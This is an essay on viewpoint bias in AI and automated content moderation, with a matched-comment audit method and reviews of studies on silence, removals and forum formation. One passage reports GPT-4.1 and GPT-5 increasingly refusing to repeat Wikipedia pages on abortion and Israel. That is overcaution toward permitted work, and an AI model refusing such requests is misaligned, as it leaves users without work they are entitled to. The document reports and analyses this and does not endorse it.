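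Haiku flagged far more comments than people did, so some of this was general strictness. But when Yue and Vance set seven models to flag only as many comments as the human raters had, every model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. Haiku made the same mistake on Reddit and on Wikipedia's talk pages. Showing it the comment being replied to did not solve the problem.

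The study didn't record anyone's opinions, but it's hard to disagree with someone at length without addressing them, and replies deep in a thread contain "you" far more often than opening comments do. If supporters of compulsory helmets mostly start threads and opponents mostly reply to them, a model biased against comments containing "you" will remove more of the opponents' polite comments, even if views on helmets don't affect its decisions.

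Yue and Vance also proved that a model can have a high kappa and still make errors of this kind. With a kappa of 0.9, which most developers would be very happy with, a model's ratings could show toxicity rising or falling steeply as a thread gets deeper, depending on where its few mistakes are. An auditor therefore has to examine the errors separately for each kind of comment.

### Why a single audit dates

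Audits go out of date because companies change their models, sometimes without saying so. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to track such changes. Every two weeks it prompted models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, and counted the refusals. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation service every week.

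Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent in early September. The GPT-5 increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", so the percentages exaggerate the size of the changes. OpenAI had announced neither change.

A model can also give different answers to the same request on the same day. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the page "Anti-abortion movements" in 100 separate requests. It refused 75 times, although it had not refused in the regular checks. It never refused in 100 control requests with the page "Skilled worker". An audit that submits each comment once may therefore miss a bias that affects most attempts, especially in borderline cases.

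Dai and colleagues' figures are weak evidence of how either model would moderate a forum, because refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is different from removing a member's comment, and they found that GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in most of its refusals. But audits of forum moderators also need to be repeated. For example, Reddit's September 2026 update to the Rules Hub models would have put any test from August out of date.

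Audit results don't transfer well between suppliers either. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven leading systems on identical content and found that the choice of system strongly affected what counted as hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they did the work, the systems were more consistent on race, gender and sexual orientation than on groups defined by education, class or interest. Many online communities form around an interest, so published audits may be least reliable for the people these communities attack and defend.

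### A matched test for one community

A community can run its own audit with pairs of comments that match in everything except viewpoint. Hartmann and colleagues used a simple version of this method. They swapped the name of one social group for another and kept the rest of the sentence the same, so that any change in the score had to come from the name. A test for viewpoint bias has to swap opinions, which takes more work:

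1. Choose a few questions on which members really disagree, and collect polite comments from both sides.
2. Ask members to rewrite each comment so that it argues for the opposite conclusion, with the same length, tone and kind of evidence. Keep the number of times it says "you" the same.
3. Have people from both sides judge every comment against the written rules before anyone sees the system's decision. Set aside the pairs they can't agree on, and report how many there were.
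4. Run the remaining comments through the system exactly as the community uses it, with the same rules, precedents, thread and decision threshold. Repeat each one several times, and count it as removed if most runs remove it.
5. Report the false-removal rate for each viewpoint. Add some pairs that contain insults, and report separately how many of those the system misses on each side.
6. Repeat the test whenever the rules or the model change, and every few months in any case.

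Suppose the cycling subreddit tests 200 compliant pairs, and the system removes 18 of the comments against compulsory helmets and 6 of those in favour, for false-removal rates of 9 and 3 percent. In three of the pairs it removes both comments, which gives no evidence about bias either way. That leaves 15 pairs in which it removes only the opponent's comment and 3 in which it removes only the supporter's. An even-handed system would produce a split that uneven in fewer than one in a hundred audits. With only 50 pairs, the same rates would give a split of about 4 to 1, and an even-handed system would produce one at least that uneven more than a third of the time. Small communities may struggle to write enough pairs, and auditing a system with very low false-removal rates would take thousands.

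The most serious weakness of testing with mirrored comments is that arguments rarely have exact counterparts. "It should be a personal choice" has no natural equivalent on the other side, since "it should be the law" is blunter. A rewritten comment may also sound artificial, and the system may react to that. Having people from each side write half of the originals would at least keep the awkward rewrites from all expressing the same side's view.

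Judgements about which comments break the rules can be biased too. If the judges all come from the majority, they may find the minority's comments ruder, and the audit will then record wrongful removals as correct. Recruiting judges from both sides helps, but they may disagree about the same comment, as members of r/ChangeMyView did. Dropping every disputed pair leaves the easiest cases, where bias is least likely to appear, so the auditor should also publish the results for those pairs.

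Matching can hide a real disadvantage. If opponents of helmets write more replies, or more often use a dialect that the model misclassifies, pairs with the same wording on both sides will show no gap. The community should therefore also check a random sample of real comments, including ones the system removed, and compare the two sides' false-removal rates. Yue and Vance reduce the labelling this requires by using the model's scores to help choose which comments people label, then correcting for the uneven selection. A thousand human labels were enough to show that the rise in toxicity in Haiku's scores for deeper threads was false.

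Finally, the matched test covers only the software, so it would miss uneven reporting by members, which may have happened on Ravelry. An auditor could test the whole process by posting the pairs as ordinary comments, but that would mean planting hundreds of fake opinions in the subreddit, and its members would have good reason to object.

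## How members react to removals and to being in the minority

An audit can test an AI moderator only on comments that people have written. Whether members write them depends partly on how they expect others to respond, and on what happened the last time a moderator or bot removed something they wrote. Surveys tend to find that people with unpopular views keep quiet, while studies that count posts often find that people post about as much after moderation as before, or more. Both can be true, because post counts don't show whose opinions are missing.

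### Views that members keep to themselves

For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein needed opinions that members hold but don't post, so they asked GPT-4 for 40 topics likely to divide r/politics and r/worldnews, with opposing views on each. They discarded topics that were unclear or that members found irrelevant or unfamiliar, and drew 11 of the rest at random, including abortion rights, affirmative action and drone warfare. To test whether the topics were realistic, they showed members each one beside four from real arguments in the same subreddit and asked which was least likely to appear there. Members picked the GPT-4 topic 18.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

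The respondents were Americans who said they were active in political subreddits and had passed a short quiz about them. For each topic, they chose the view they agreed with, estimated how much of the subreddit shared it, and said whether the subreddit should allow it. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to post it from their main account if nobody else had posted it yet. The researchers dropped 74 answers in which people thought the subreddit should not allow their own view, so the remaining opinions are close to what members themselves consider legitimate dissent. The final analysis used 439 answers from 58 people, 21 of them Democrats and 21 Republicans, in twelve subreddits.

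When respondents thought they were in the minority, they rated themselves likely to post their view (5 or more) 27.9 percent of the time. For views they thought the majority shared, the paper gives 47.2 percent in one place and 52.8 percent in another. The two figures add up to 100, so one of them is probably the share of views that people were unlikely to post or unsure about posting.

The paper's best-known figure, that people who feel outnumbered stay silent 72.1 percent of the time (72.6 percent in an earlier version), makes the effect of being in the minority sound larger than it is. It counts a neutral rating of 4 as silence, and by the same measure people would also keep about half of their majority views to themselves. The difference between the two groups is 19 or 25 percentage points, depending on which majority figure is right. The minority group also includes anyone who thought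 that most members were neutral.

A gap of that size is still large enough to distort a discussion, and it affects many people. Of the 58 respondents, 42 held at least one view they believed was in the minority. The gap varied by topic. On affirmative action, people were about four times as likely to post a majority view as a minority one, while on drone warfare they were slightly more willing to post minority views.

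Respondents were less shy about upvoting, which is anonymous, than about posting. They were likely to upvote 65.4 percent of minority views and 83.0 percent of majority views, and just over half of the minority views they were unwilling to post. An unpopular opinion can therefore have considerable quiet support, but members can show it only if somebody posts the opinion first. An AI moderator that wrongly removes that comment also removes the other supporters' safest way of agreeing with it.

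People who are silent in one subreddit may speak in another. All but four of the respondents were active in more than one community, and opposition to abortion was a minority view in r/politics but the majority view in r/conservative. Someone who kept quiet about opposing abortion in r/politics could make the argument in r/conservative, but the members of r/politics still wouldn't hear it.

### Removal rates and perceived diversity

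The researchers' results suggested that active moderation made people less willing to post minority views. They had expected the opposite, because moderation should reduce the fear of personal attacks. In support of that expectation, they cite Wadden and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to post in moderated discussions of mental health than in unmoderated ones, and Wise and colleagues, who found people more willing to join a moderated political community.

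They used a regression to estimate how each factor changed the seven-point rating. In an otherwise average subreddit, people rated their likelihood of posting a minority view 0.66 points lower than that of posting a majority view. The interaction between minority status and the subreddit's removal rate was −0.31 (*p* = 0.03), meaning that the gap grew by 0.31 points with each standard deviation increase in the removal rate. It would be about 0.97 points in a subreddit one standard deviation above average and 0.35 points in one that far below.

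Perceived diversity had the opposite association. Its interaction with minority status was +0.29 (*p* = 0.03), so the gap shrank to about 0.37 points where respondents rated the members' diversity one standard deviation above average. Willingness to post minority views rose by 0.21 and willingness to post majority views fell by 0.08, which together account for the 0.29 change in the gap. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* treats the full 0.29 as the increase in willingness to post minority views, which slightly overstates it.

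These are weak grounds for telling moderators to remove less. The study covered only twelve subreddits, so there were only twelve removal rates to compare. Those rates cover posts that moderators removed in 2022 and 2023, whereas the survey asked about comments. People may not act as they say they would in an imaginary thread. Bitter arguments in a subreddit may also both make more removals necessary and frighten off its minority, in which case cutting removals could make things worse. Adding the interactions to the regression raised the share of variation that the measured factors explained from 24.4 to only 25.4 percent, and the researchers found no similar interactions for upvoting.

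The removal rate looks like an even poorer guide when the subreddits are compared individually. r/changemyview, a forum for disagreement, had the highest rate, at 41.5 percent, and r/conspiracy had the lowest, at 16.0 percent. In a few cases respondents were more willing to post an opinion when they were in the minority than when they were in the majority, and all of those cases involved one of these two subreddits. Many of the removals in r/changemyview enforce the rule that a direct reply must challenge the original post. People with unpopular opinions have less to fear from these removals than from a lower rate of removals aimed at opinions.

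Members may not know why moderators removed something. The researchers cite earlier work in which people whose posts were removed often blamed their unpopular opinions or the moderators' politics, when the posts may just have broken a rule. The researchers recommend giving at least a brief explanation.

### After a bot removes a post

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined what people did after a removal, using 11.8 million explanations that moderators had left for named users in 61,261 subreddits between 2021 and 2025. People showed less of what the researchers call self-censorship and more compliance after an explanation from a bot than after one from a human moderator or a moderation team's shared account.

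The researchers classified moderator accounts by username. They counted any account with "bot" or "auto" in its name as a bot and any with "modteam" as a team account, and presumed that the rest were people. This will misclassify some accounts, but a more serious difficulty is that bots and people do different work. Of the 10.2 million explanations from bots, 55 percent concerned problems with an account, such as its being too new or having too little karma, the score that members earn from other people's votes. The share was 18 percent for team accounts and 15 percent for personal accounts. Someone who learns that their account is too new has little reason to feel rejected and can return when it is old enough.

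The measure of self-censorship also favours bots that deal with new accounts. It starts from

log(*N*after / (*N*before + 1))

where *N*before and *N*after are the numbers of posts in equal periods before and after the removal. The 1 stands for the post that the moderator removed. A formula then converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, which passes 0.5 when someone's posting falls below about 16 percent of its earlier level. A regular with 19 earlier posts and two later ones scores 0.66. A newcomer with no earlier posts and a single later one scores 0.07, however discouraged they feel, because their posting had almost no room to fall. As written, the formula has no finite value for somebody who never posts again, so the results also depend on how the researchers treated the clearest cases of withdrawal.

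The kind of violation can't fully explain the difference between bots and human moderators, because Zhou and colleagues found a difference within every category. It was largest for harmful or illegal content. But cases within a category can still differ. Under harmful content, for example, a bot may catch a link to a banned website while a person handles a threat against another member. The bots also worked in more than 51,000 subreddits and the team accounts in about 1,600, so the two groups often dealt with different communities.

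The differences were also modest. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average self-censorship score after a bot's explanation was 0.085 lower than after a team account's and 0.072 lower than after a personal account's. The researchers suggest that people accept a bot's decision more easily because they see it as impersonal and bound by rules, and that a team account makes people feel that an appeal is impossible. The first idea is plausible, but the second has little support, because the scores for team and personal accounts differed by only 0.013 and the study didn't ask anybody how they felt.

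Even if people take a bot's decisions less personally, the same may not be true of an AI moderator's. Checking an account's age requires no interpretation, but labelling a polite objection "disrespectful" is a judgement, and the writer may resent it as much as one made by a person. Simple checks can also disadvantage dissenters. Unpopular comments attract downvotes, which lower their writers' karma, and a minimum-karma rule may then keep those writers out.

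The measure of compliance is harder to interpret than its name suggests. The researchers call somebody resistant if moderators keep acting on their later posts, and calculate compliance as

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

The measure therefore counts people as compliant if they neither withdraw nor reoffend, so it can't distinguish someone who has accepted a rule from someone who has quietly given up an opinion. Suppose moderators of the cycling subreddit remove comments against compulsory helmets from two members. The first had insulted somebody, and afterwards makes the same argument politely. The second had been polite, and afterwards writes only about tyres. If both post as often as before and have no more comments removed, they get the same high score. A third member who keeps posting polite objections, which a biased moderator keeps removing, counts as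 resistant.

### Deletions on Facebook

The effect of an automated deletion is easier to isolate when software acts at a fixed threshold. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million public comments by American adults on Facebook. Cheng was employed by Meta, Facebook's parent company. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they changed a setting. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the writers.

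Comments just below and just above the deletion threshold should be almost alike, as with the flagged edits on Wikipedia. The threshold was not absolute, though, because Facebook deleted some comments below it after users reported them and spared some above it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = change in later behaviour at the threshold / change in the probability of deletion at the threshold

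For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.05 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.1 fewer later violations per person.

The table shows the estimates for people with no recent violations. Each row covers the whole period since the deletion, and the brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

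| Period after deletion | Change in number of comments and posts | Change in number that Facebook hid or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 days | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 days | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
| 28 days | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

People whose comments fell just short of the threshold wrote about 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook acted on 0.23 of them on average. A deletion therefore cut a person's commenting by roughly a third in the first week and their violations by half. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not, in the longer run, from commenting. The deterrent effect on rule-breaking is well supported. The conclusion about commenting is a reasonable reading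 of the estimates, but the interval at 28 days is so wide that a lasting loss of ten comments per person is possible.

A deletion also affected other people in the thread. Among threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, those just below the threshold went on to receive about 28 more, and deletion reduced that number by about 13. Facebook would have hidden or deleted only about one of those 13. The other 12 may have been angry replies to a threat, whose loss would matter little, or ordinary conversation. The researchers take the fall in violations as a sign that deletion kept discussions from derailing. They may be right, but the number of permitted comments fell by much more in absolute terms.

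Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour. This suggests that an AI moderator that is unsure about a case may be able to take this milder action without discouraging the writer. But the writers may not have noticed that their comments were hidden, and an opinion that readers can't easily see contributes little to a debate.

These results don't apply directly to dissent. The classifier targeted threats and incitement, which few communities would defend as legitimate disagreement. The researchers also counted only violations that Facebook acted on, so some of the improvement could come from people who learned which wording the software missed. Facebook also left no sign of a deletion for other readers, whereas Reddit marks removals with a visible "[removed]".

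### Later posts that earn more upvotes

People on Reddit may learn from those notices. In *Balancing Acts*, Shan and Qiu (2026) studied more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. After moderators removed a user's post, that user broke fewer rules and received more upvotes on later posts. The effects were stronger when moderators explained the removal or pointed to guidelines. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed, according to the University of Florida's account of the research, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026).

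The researchers treat upvotes as a sign of quality, and they probably often are. Someone who learns to include a source or choose a clearer title deserves a better reception. But upvotes also measure agreement. If an opponent of compulsory helmets responds to a removal by posting photographs of mountain passes instead of arguing, that person will get more upvotes and commit fewer violations. By both measures the removal has improved this person's contributions, although the subreddit has lost an argument that its rules allowed.

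To separate learning from conformity, a researcher would have to check whether members' later posts still expressed the opinion that had led to the removal. If they did, and more readers upvoted them, the moderators would have helped those members make their case.

Every removal in Zhou's data came with an explanation, and longer explanations were associated with more resistance, especially over harmful content and low-quality posts. Explanations that gave reasons or had a warm tone were associated with less. Moderators may write more to people who are already arguing with them, so the length itself may not cause the resistance. Shan and Qiu's finding supports explaining removals more strongly than Zhou's supports leaving them unexplained, but neither supports sending everyone a long explanation.

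### Rules that members can see

Moderators can also tell people the rules before they post. In 2016 the moderators of r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers, agreed to a randomised experiment on this. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes how software placed a comment listing the rules at the top of some threads for 29 days. The comment also gave the penalties for breaking the rules and the number of moderators. The moderators arranged the experiment so that they couldn't see which threads had the comment.

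In 2,190 threads about journal articles, posting a notice of the rules increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70 percent on average and raised the chance that a newcomer's comment followed the rules by 8 percentage points. Moderators had removed about 52 percent of newcomers' comments in the month before. If that rate had held in threads without the notice, a thread with 100 newcomer comments would have had 48 acceptable comments and 52 removals. A similar thread with the notice would have had 170 newcomer comments, with about 95 acceptable and about 75 removed.

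This is the best evidence that visible moderation can encourage people to speak, because threads got the notice at random. It is less clear why the notice worked. The abstract of *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* attributes the result to changes in both who joined and how people behaved. But Matias lists as a limitation that the software only had data on accounts that commented, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

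The effect also seems to depend on the notice and the setting. The first analysis of the data, by Matias (2016), included 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where a notice cut newcomers' comments by about 65 percent. That notice was longer, explained how experts could get a label beside their names, and didn't mention the number of moderators. Newcomers may have decided that the session was not for them. The estimate is very rough because there were so few sessions, and a second model is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 10 to 86 percent. Matias also had not planned to compare the two kinds of thread. Still, a moderator who tries to reproduce the r/science result by pinning a long list of instructions could end up with fewer newcomers.

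In a more recent experiment on political discussion, reminders about civility changed neither participation nor toxicity. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, put 520 Americans into six private subreddits to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Two groups received reminders to stay civil and on topic, along with Reddit's built-in spam filter. In another two, people earned $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, and the last two groups were controls. The payments spread participation somewhat more evenly.

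There were only two groups per condition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The discussions were also already very polite, so a reminder had little to improve, and the researchers note that they didn't back it up by removing or penalising toxic comments. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) likewise found that none of seven kinds of message significantly changed how 4,081 people engaged with harmful content in a simulated newsfeed. Messages about what other people usually do did increase engagement with fairly harmless content, so a notice may do more to reassure reasonable people than to restrain abusive ones.

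The surveys in the six private groups help explain whom a notice might reassure. People who never commented were more likely to see the discussion as toxic, polarised and disrespectful. Among those who did comment, people who saw it that way tended to write more. People also tended to write more if their opinions were further from those they attributed to the group, the reverse of what the spiral of silence would predict. Oswald and colleagues suggest that unpleasant discussions select for people who don't mind unpleasantness. If so, removal records probably do contain a disproportionate share of the blunter dissenters.

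People whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes also went on to comment more. The majority in a subreddit can therefore discourage the minority through votes alone, and a perfectly fair AI moderator would not change that.

### How newcomers come to write like everyone else

Members who stay may gradually adapt to the group. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures this through vocabulary. A statistical model attributes each word in a member's comments either to the subreddit's own way of writing or to subreddits where that member had posted the month before. The model's conformity score is the share of words attributed to the subreddit's own way of writing.

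In comments from November 2025, three subreddits that the researchers had expected to be conformist (r/AskHistorians, r/photocritique and r/ChangeMyView) averaged 0.85. Three with looser expectations, including r/pics and r/AskReddit, averaged 0.40. People who had written more than five comments in a subreddit generally used more of its language than newcomers did, except in r/AskHistorians and r/pics.

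The researchers also tested whether newcomers change a group's language by bringing habits from elsewhere. On 2018 data from about 100 growing subreddits (the paper gives both 100 and 112), a model that allowed newcomers and the group to influence each other predicted new comments better than one in which everyone adopted the group's language completely. Most of that advantage came from August. In the other six months the two models performed almost equally well. This suggests that newcomers adapt to the group far more than they change it.

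None of this shows that newcomers adopt the group's opinions. Opponents and supporters of compulsory helmets both write about helmets, injuries and laws, and an opponent who has learned the subreddit's jargon may argue more effectively. r/ChangeMyView has strict rules and a distinctive way of writing, yet its members are there to disagree. The gap between newcomers and long-standing members may also exist because people who never took to a group's style left before writing six comments.

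An AI moderator could make this kind of adaptation matter more. A model trained on comments that moderators kept may flag a newcomer's unfamiliar phrasing, whatever opinion it expresses. A dissenter who is also new would then be at a disadvantage because of both phrasing and opinion, and practice would fix only the phrasing.

### When moderation frees speech and when it chills it

How members react to removals depends largely on whom they fear. Those who keep quiet because they expect insults from other members can benefit when moderators remove insults. This was true of the silent members of Oswald's groups and may have been true of the newcomers to r/science. Members who expect to have their own comments removed gain nothing from more removals unless they can see that the removals concern something else. Both kinds of members may belong to the same subreddit and even share the same opinion.

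A single removal can therefore have either effect. If an AI moderator removes an insult aimed at an opponent of compulsory helmets, other opponents who know why it was removed will feel safer, but those who see only "[removed]" may be put off joining in.

Members can also live with rules on conduct or format more easily than with vague ones, because they can change the comment and keep the opinion. Someone whose post is removed for a missing source can add the source, but someone whose polite objection is removed as "low quality" has no obvious correction to make except to stop objecting. The type of rule would explain r/changemyview's combination of strict enforcement and open disagreement better than the removal rate does.

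Total participation is a poor test of which effect is stronger. If weekly comments from supporters of compulsory helmets rise from 80 to 110 after the cycling subreddit installs an AI moderator, while those from opponents fall from 20 to 15, the subreddit has 25 percent more comments but the opponents' share has dropped from 20 to 12 percent. That drop may then discourage more opponents, as equilibrium models of silence describe. The r/science and Facebook studies didn't record people's opinions, so a shift like this could have gone undetected in either.

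A community can adapt Zhao's questionnaire to check whether an AI moderator makes members less willing to dissent. Before switching the moderator on, it can ask members anonymously what they think about a few disputed questions, such as helmets, whether they believe most others agree, and whether they would share their view in the subreddit. It can ask again a few months later. If opponents of helmets have become more willing to speak, the system is probably helping them, even if it removes a lot. If they have become less willing while supporters have not, the moderators should find out why, even if every removal they check was correct.

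## Models in which neutral enforcement silences a minority

Opponents of compulsory helmets might post less after a cycling subreddit installs an AI moderator, even if the system removes only insults and makes no mistakes. An audit comparing matched posts from each side would find no viewpoint bias in the removals, because there is none. Researchers have modelled several explanations for such a decline, and these differ enough to be tested against one another.

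### When civil posts reach more hostile readers

Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, describe a platform whose users belong to a majority or a minority and write either civil or toxic posts. A reader's utility from a post, meaning how much the reader enjoys it, is

*U* = *αH* + (1 − *α*)*V* + *ε*

*H* is 0 if the writer is on the reader's side and −1 if not. *V* is 0 for a civil post and −1 for a toxic one. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, is how much readers care about the writer's side compared with the tone. The last term, *ε*, represents individual taste and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Readers like a post if *U* is at least 0 and dislike it if *U* is −0.5 or lower. Likes and dislikes include friendly and hostile comments as well as votes.

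Suppose that 70 percent of the cycling subreddit's members favour compulsory helmets, 30 percent oppose them, and *α* is 0.6. For a civil post from the reader's own side, *U* is just *ε*, so the probability of a like is 0.5 and that of a dislike is 0.25. For a civil post from the other side, *U* is *ε* − 0.6, and the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.55. Each view of an opponent's civil post therefore brings, on average,

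likes: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29

dislikes: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.46

A supporter's civil post gets 0.41 likes and 0.34 dislikes per view. If a dislike hurts as much as a like pleases, the supporter gains a net 0.07 per view, while the opponent loses 0.17.

Posts compete for attention, so when moderators remove the toxic ones, each civil post reaches more people. The extra views increase a supporter's gain from posting and an opponent's loss. Writers also have their own reasons for posting, which are random in the model, so the extra views make supporters somewhat more likely to post and opponents somewhat less likely.

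This result depends on *α* and on how unevenly the community is split. When likes and dislikes count equally, a civil writer's payoff per view is 0.25 minus *α* times the share of readers on the other side. With a 70/30 split, removing toxic posts makes both sides post more if *α* is below about 0.36 and both post less if it is above about 0.83. Between those values, the majority posts more and the minority less, whichever side wrote most of the toxic posts. In an evenly divided community, the two thresholds meet at 0.5, so moderation can't affect the sides in opposite ways.

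The effect may be too small to notice. Suppose a fifth of the subreddit's members write toxic posts, split evenly between the two sides. In the model, removing every toxic post gives each civil post about 15 percent more reach. The probability that a civil opponent posts falls from 45.6 to 44.9 percent, and for a civil supporter it rises from 51.8 to 52.1 percent. A larger effect would require writers to care more about reactions relative to their own reasons for posting, and Bao and Liu assumed the relative weight of the two instead of estimating it from data. They expect the imbalance to grow if dissatisfied readers can leave, which their model doesn't allow.

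The model fits a subreddit worst in assuming that moderators remove toxic posts but leave hostile reactions alone. Much of the hostility on Reddit comes in comments, which an AI moderator can also remove. In the 70/30 example, opponents gain from extra views once a dislike hurts less than about 0.63 times as much as a like pleases. If removing abusive replies made the average dislike hurt 40 percent less, moderation would encourage opponents to post. Bao and Liu acknowledge that moderating reactions would reduce the weight of dislikes, but expect their result to hold over the relevant range of values. Reddit's ranking also complicates the model, since a post with many downvotes loses prominence and may never get the extra views.

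Bao and Liu also consider feeds that show people fewer posts from the other side. This protects the minority from hostility but shrinks its audience. In the helmet example, opponents would get more likes than dislikes if the site blocked about 70 percent of the exposure between the two sides. Where readers care little about sides, the smaller audience matters more and the minority posts less. If moderation is also lax, a personalised feed leads the minority to post more toxic content, because it expects a friendlier audience.

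If readers who care only about tone made up more than about 40 percent of the subreddit, and the rest were still split 70/30, removing toxic posts would encourage both sides to write. A small group of these neutral readers helps less, and its members may fall silent because partisans on both sides respond coolly to their posts.

### Who leaves when moderators draw a line

*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) models who joins a forum and who leaves. Each person speaks from a fixed point on a line, such as the political spectrum, and likes to read posts from a certain range around it. A person's participation threshold is the share of posts that must fall within that range for them to stay. Moderators choose a window of permitted positions and ban everyone outside it. The others then repeatedly decide, one at a time, whether to be on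 the forum, and each decision changes what everyone else reads.

A hypothetical helmet forum with 90 members shows how departures can spread. The last three columns give the share of other members' posts that each group likes to read.

| Group | Members | Likes to read | Share needed | At the start | After the ban | After mild opponents leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 10 | Everyone but supporters | 50% | 55% | Banned | Banned |
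| Mild opponents | 20 | Everyone but supporters | 50% | 55% | 49% | Gone |
| Want compulsion for children only | 20 | Everyone but supporters | 40% | 55% | 49% | 32% |
| Supporters | 40 | Supporters and the children-only group | 50% | 66% | 75% | 100% |

At first everyone is content to stay. When moderators ban the ten strong opponents, the mild opponents no longer find quite enough that they like, so they leave. The members who want compulsion only for children then leave too. After a ban on ten people, the forum has lost 50 members and only one opinion remains.

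Moderation can also widen the range of opinion. If the first person to join an empty forum is a troll who will read anything but whom nobody else wants to read, later arrivals see only the troll's posts and stay away. A window that excludes the troll lets them all join. Dwork and colleagues prove that a handful of trolls can keep a forum almost empty, however many people would otherwise have joined. But the proof assumes the worst possible order of arrival. In an established forum with thousands of members, one troll's posts would be a tiny share of what people see, and few would leave because of them.

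A forum may even need opinions its owners dislike. In one of the paper's examples, the far left, centre left, centre right and far right each make up a quarter of the population, and the owners like every group except the far left. The far left will read anyone, while each of the others likes only its own posts and those of the group immediately to its left. If the owners ban the far left and the far right joins first, nobody else will join. If they allow the far left, its members attract the centre left, who attract the centre right, and eventually all four groups take part.

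Dwork and colleagues also calculate how large a community the best window can guarantee. Let *θ* be the lowest participation threshold in the population. If *θ* is above one half, some window keeps at least 2*θ* − 1 times as many people as the largest group who could all be content together. The guarantee is 80 percent when *θ* is 0.9 and 20 percent when it is 0.6, and there is no useful guarantee at one half or below. People with low thresholds are more tolerant yet harder to keep together, perhaps because they join when they like some of the posts and then drive away the people who wrote them.

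To achieve this guarantee, moderators look for a core of people who each like everything the others write, then set the window around that core. This can mean banning people who would have been happy to stay. An AI moderator tuned to keep membership high could exclude dissenters in this way without any bias against their views.

The risk of losing members does not always restrain a forum either. In another of the paper's examples, most users hold a central position and tolerate only a few others. The dominant forum can ban everyone on one side of the centre without losing anyone else, because a rival forum would start almost empty. But with a different mix of users, a new forum could attract nearly everyone.

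The model is poorly suited to studying legitimate dissent because it gives each person one position on a line. The line could represent opinion or rudeness, but not both, so the model can't distinguish someone who strongly opposes helmets but is polite from an equally strong opponent who is abusive. Opinions also never change, and in the main model members who dislike what they read leave instead of staying and keeping quiet.

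### A norm that few members believe in

Members may also pretend to agree. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated how a group can come to enforce a norm that nearly all its members privately reject. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which citizens praise an emperor's nonexistent clothes for fear of seeming stupid or unfit for office.

The simulation has 1,000 agents. In the main experiment, five true believers always follow the norm and the other 995 privately oppose it. Each opponent has a conviction *S*, spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on an agent is the share of its neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who enforce the opposite. Opponents follow two rules:

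- They comply with the norm if the pressure exceeds *S*.
- They also enforce it on others if the pressure exceeds *S* + 0.125, where 0.125 is the cost of enforcing.

The second rule is the unusual one. Centola and colleagues argue that people who follow a norm only to fit in worry that others can tell they are insincere, so they criticise deviants to hide it. True believers enforce the norm because they want others to follow it, and they stop when enough people follow it.

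If all the agents can observe one another, five believers create a pressure of only 0.005 and the norm does not spread. If each agent instead sees only eight neighbours and the believers live side by side, an opponent next to three of them feels a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. That is enough to make about two thirds of opponents enforce the norm. These opponents put pressure on their own neighbours, and the norm spreads until almost everyone enforces it. The believers can then stop enforcing it because the opponents do so.

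Scattering the five believers at random prevented the cascade. Replacing more than a tenth of the links between neighbours with links to random agents also prevented it, by giving each agent a better sample of the population. Adding five equally stubborn opponents did not. When the researchers let enforcers gradually come to believe in the norm, the norm collapsed, because the converts no longer needed to prove that they believed and stopped putting pressure on the rest.

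Everyone on a subreddit can read the same thread, so it resembles the fully connected group in which the norm failed to spread. But readers see only the members who post. If 15 of 1,000 members comment on a helmet thread and five of them are true believers, believers make up a third of the visible group, roughly the share that could start a cascade in the fully connected simulation. A small, talkative faction might therefore have the same effect as a cluster of neighbours, although the researchers did not model silent members.

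### Attacking dissenters to look sincere

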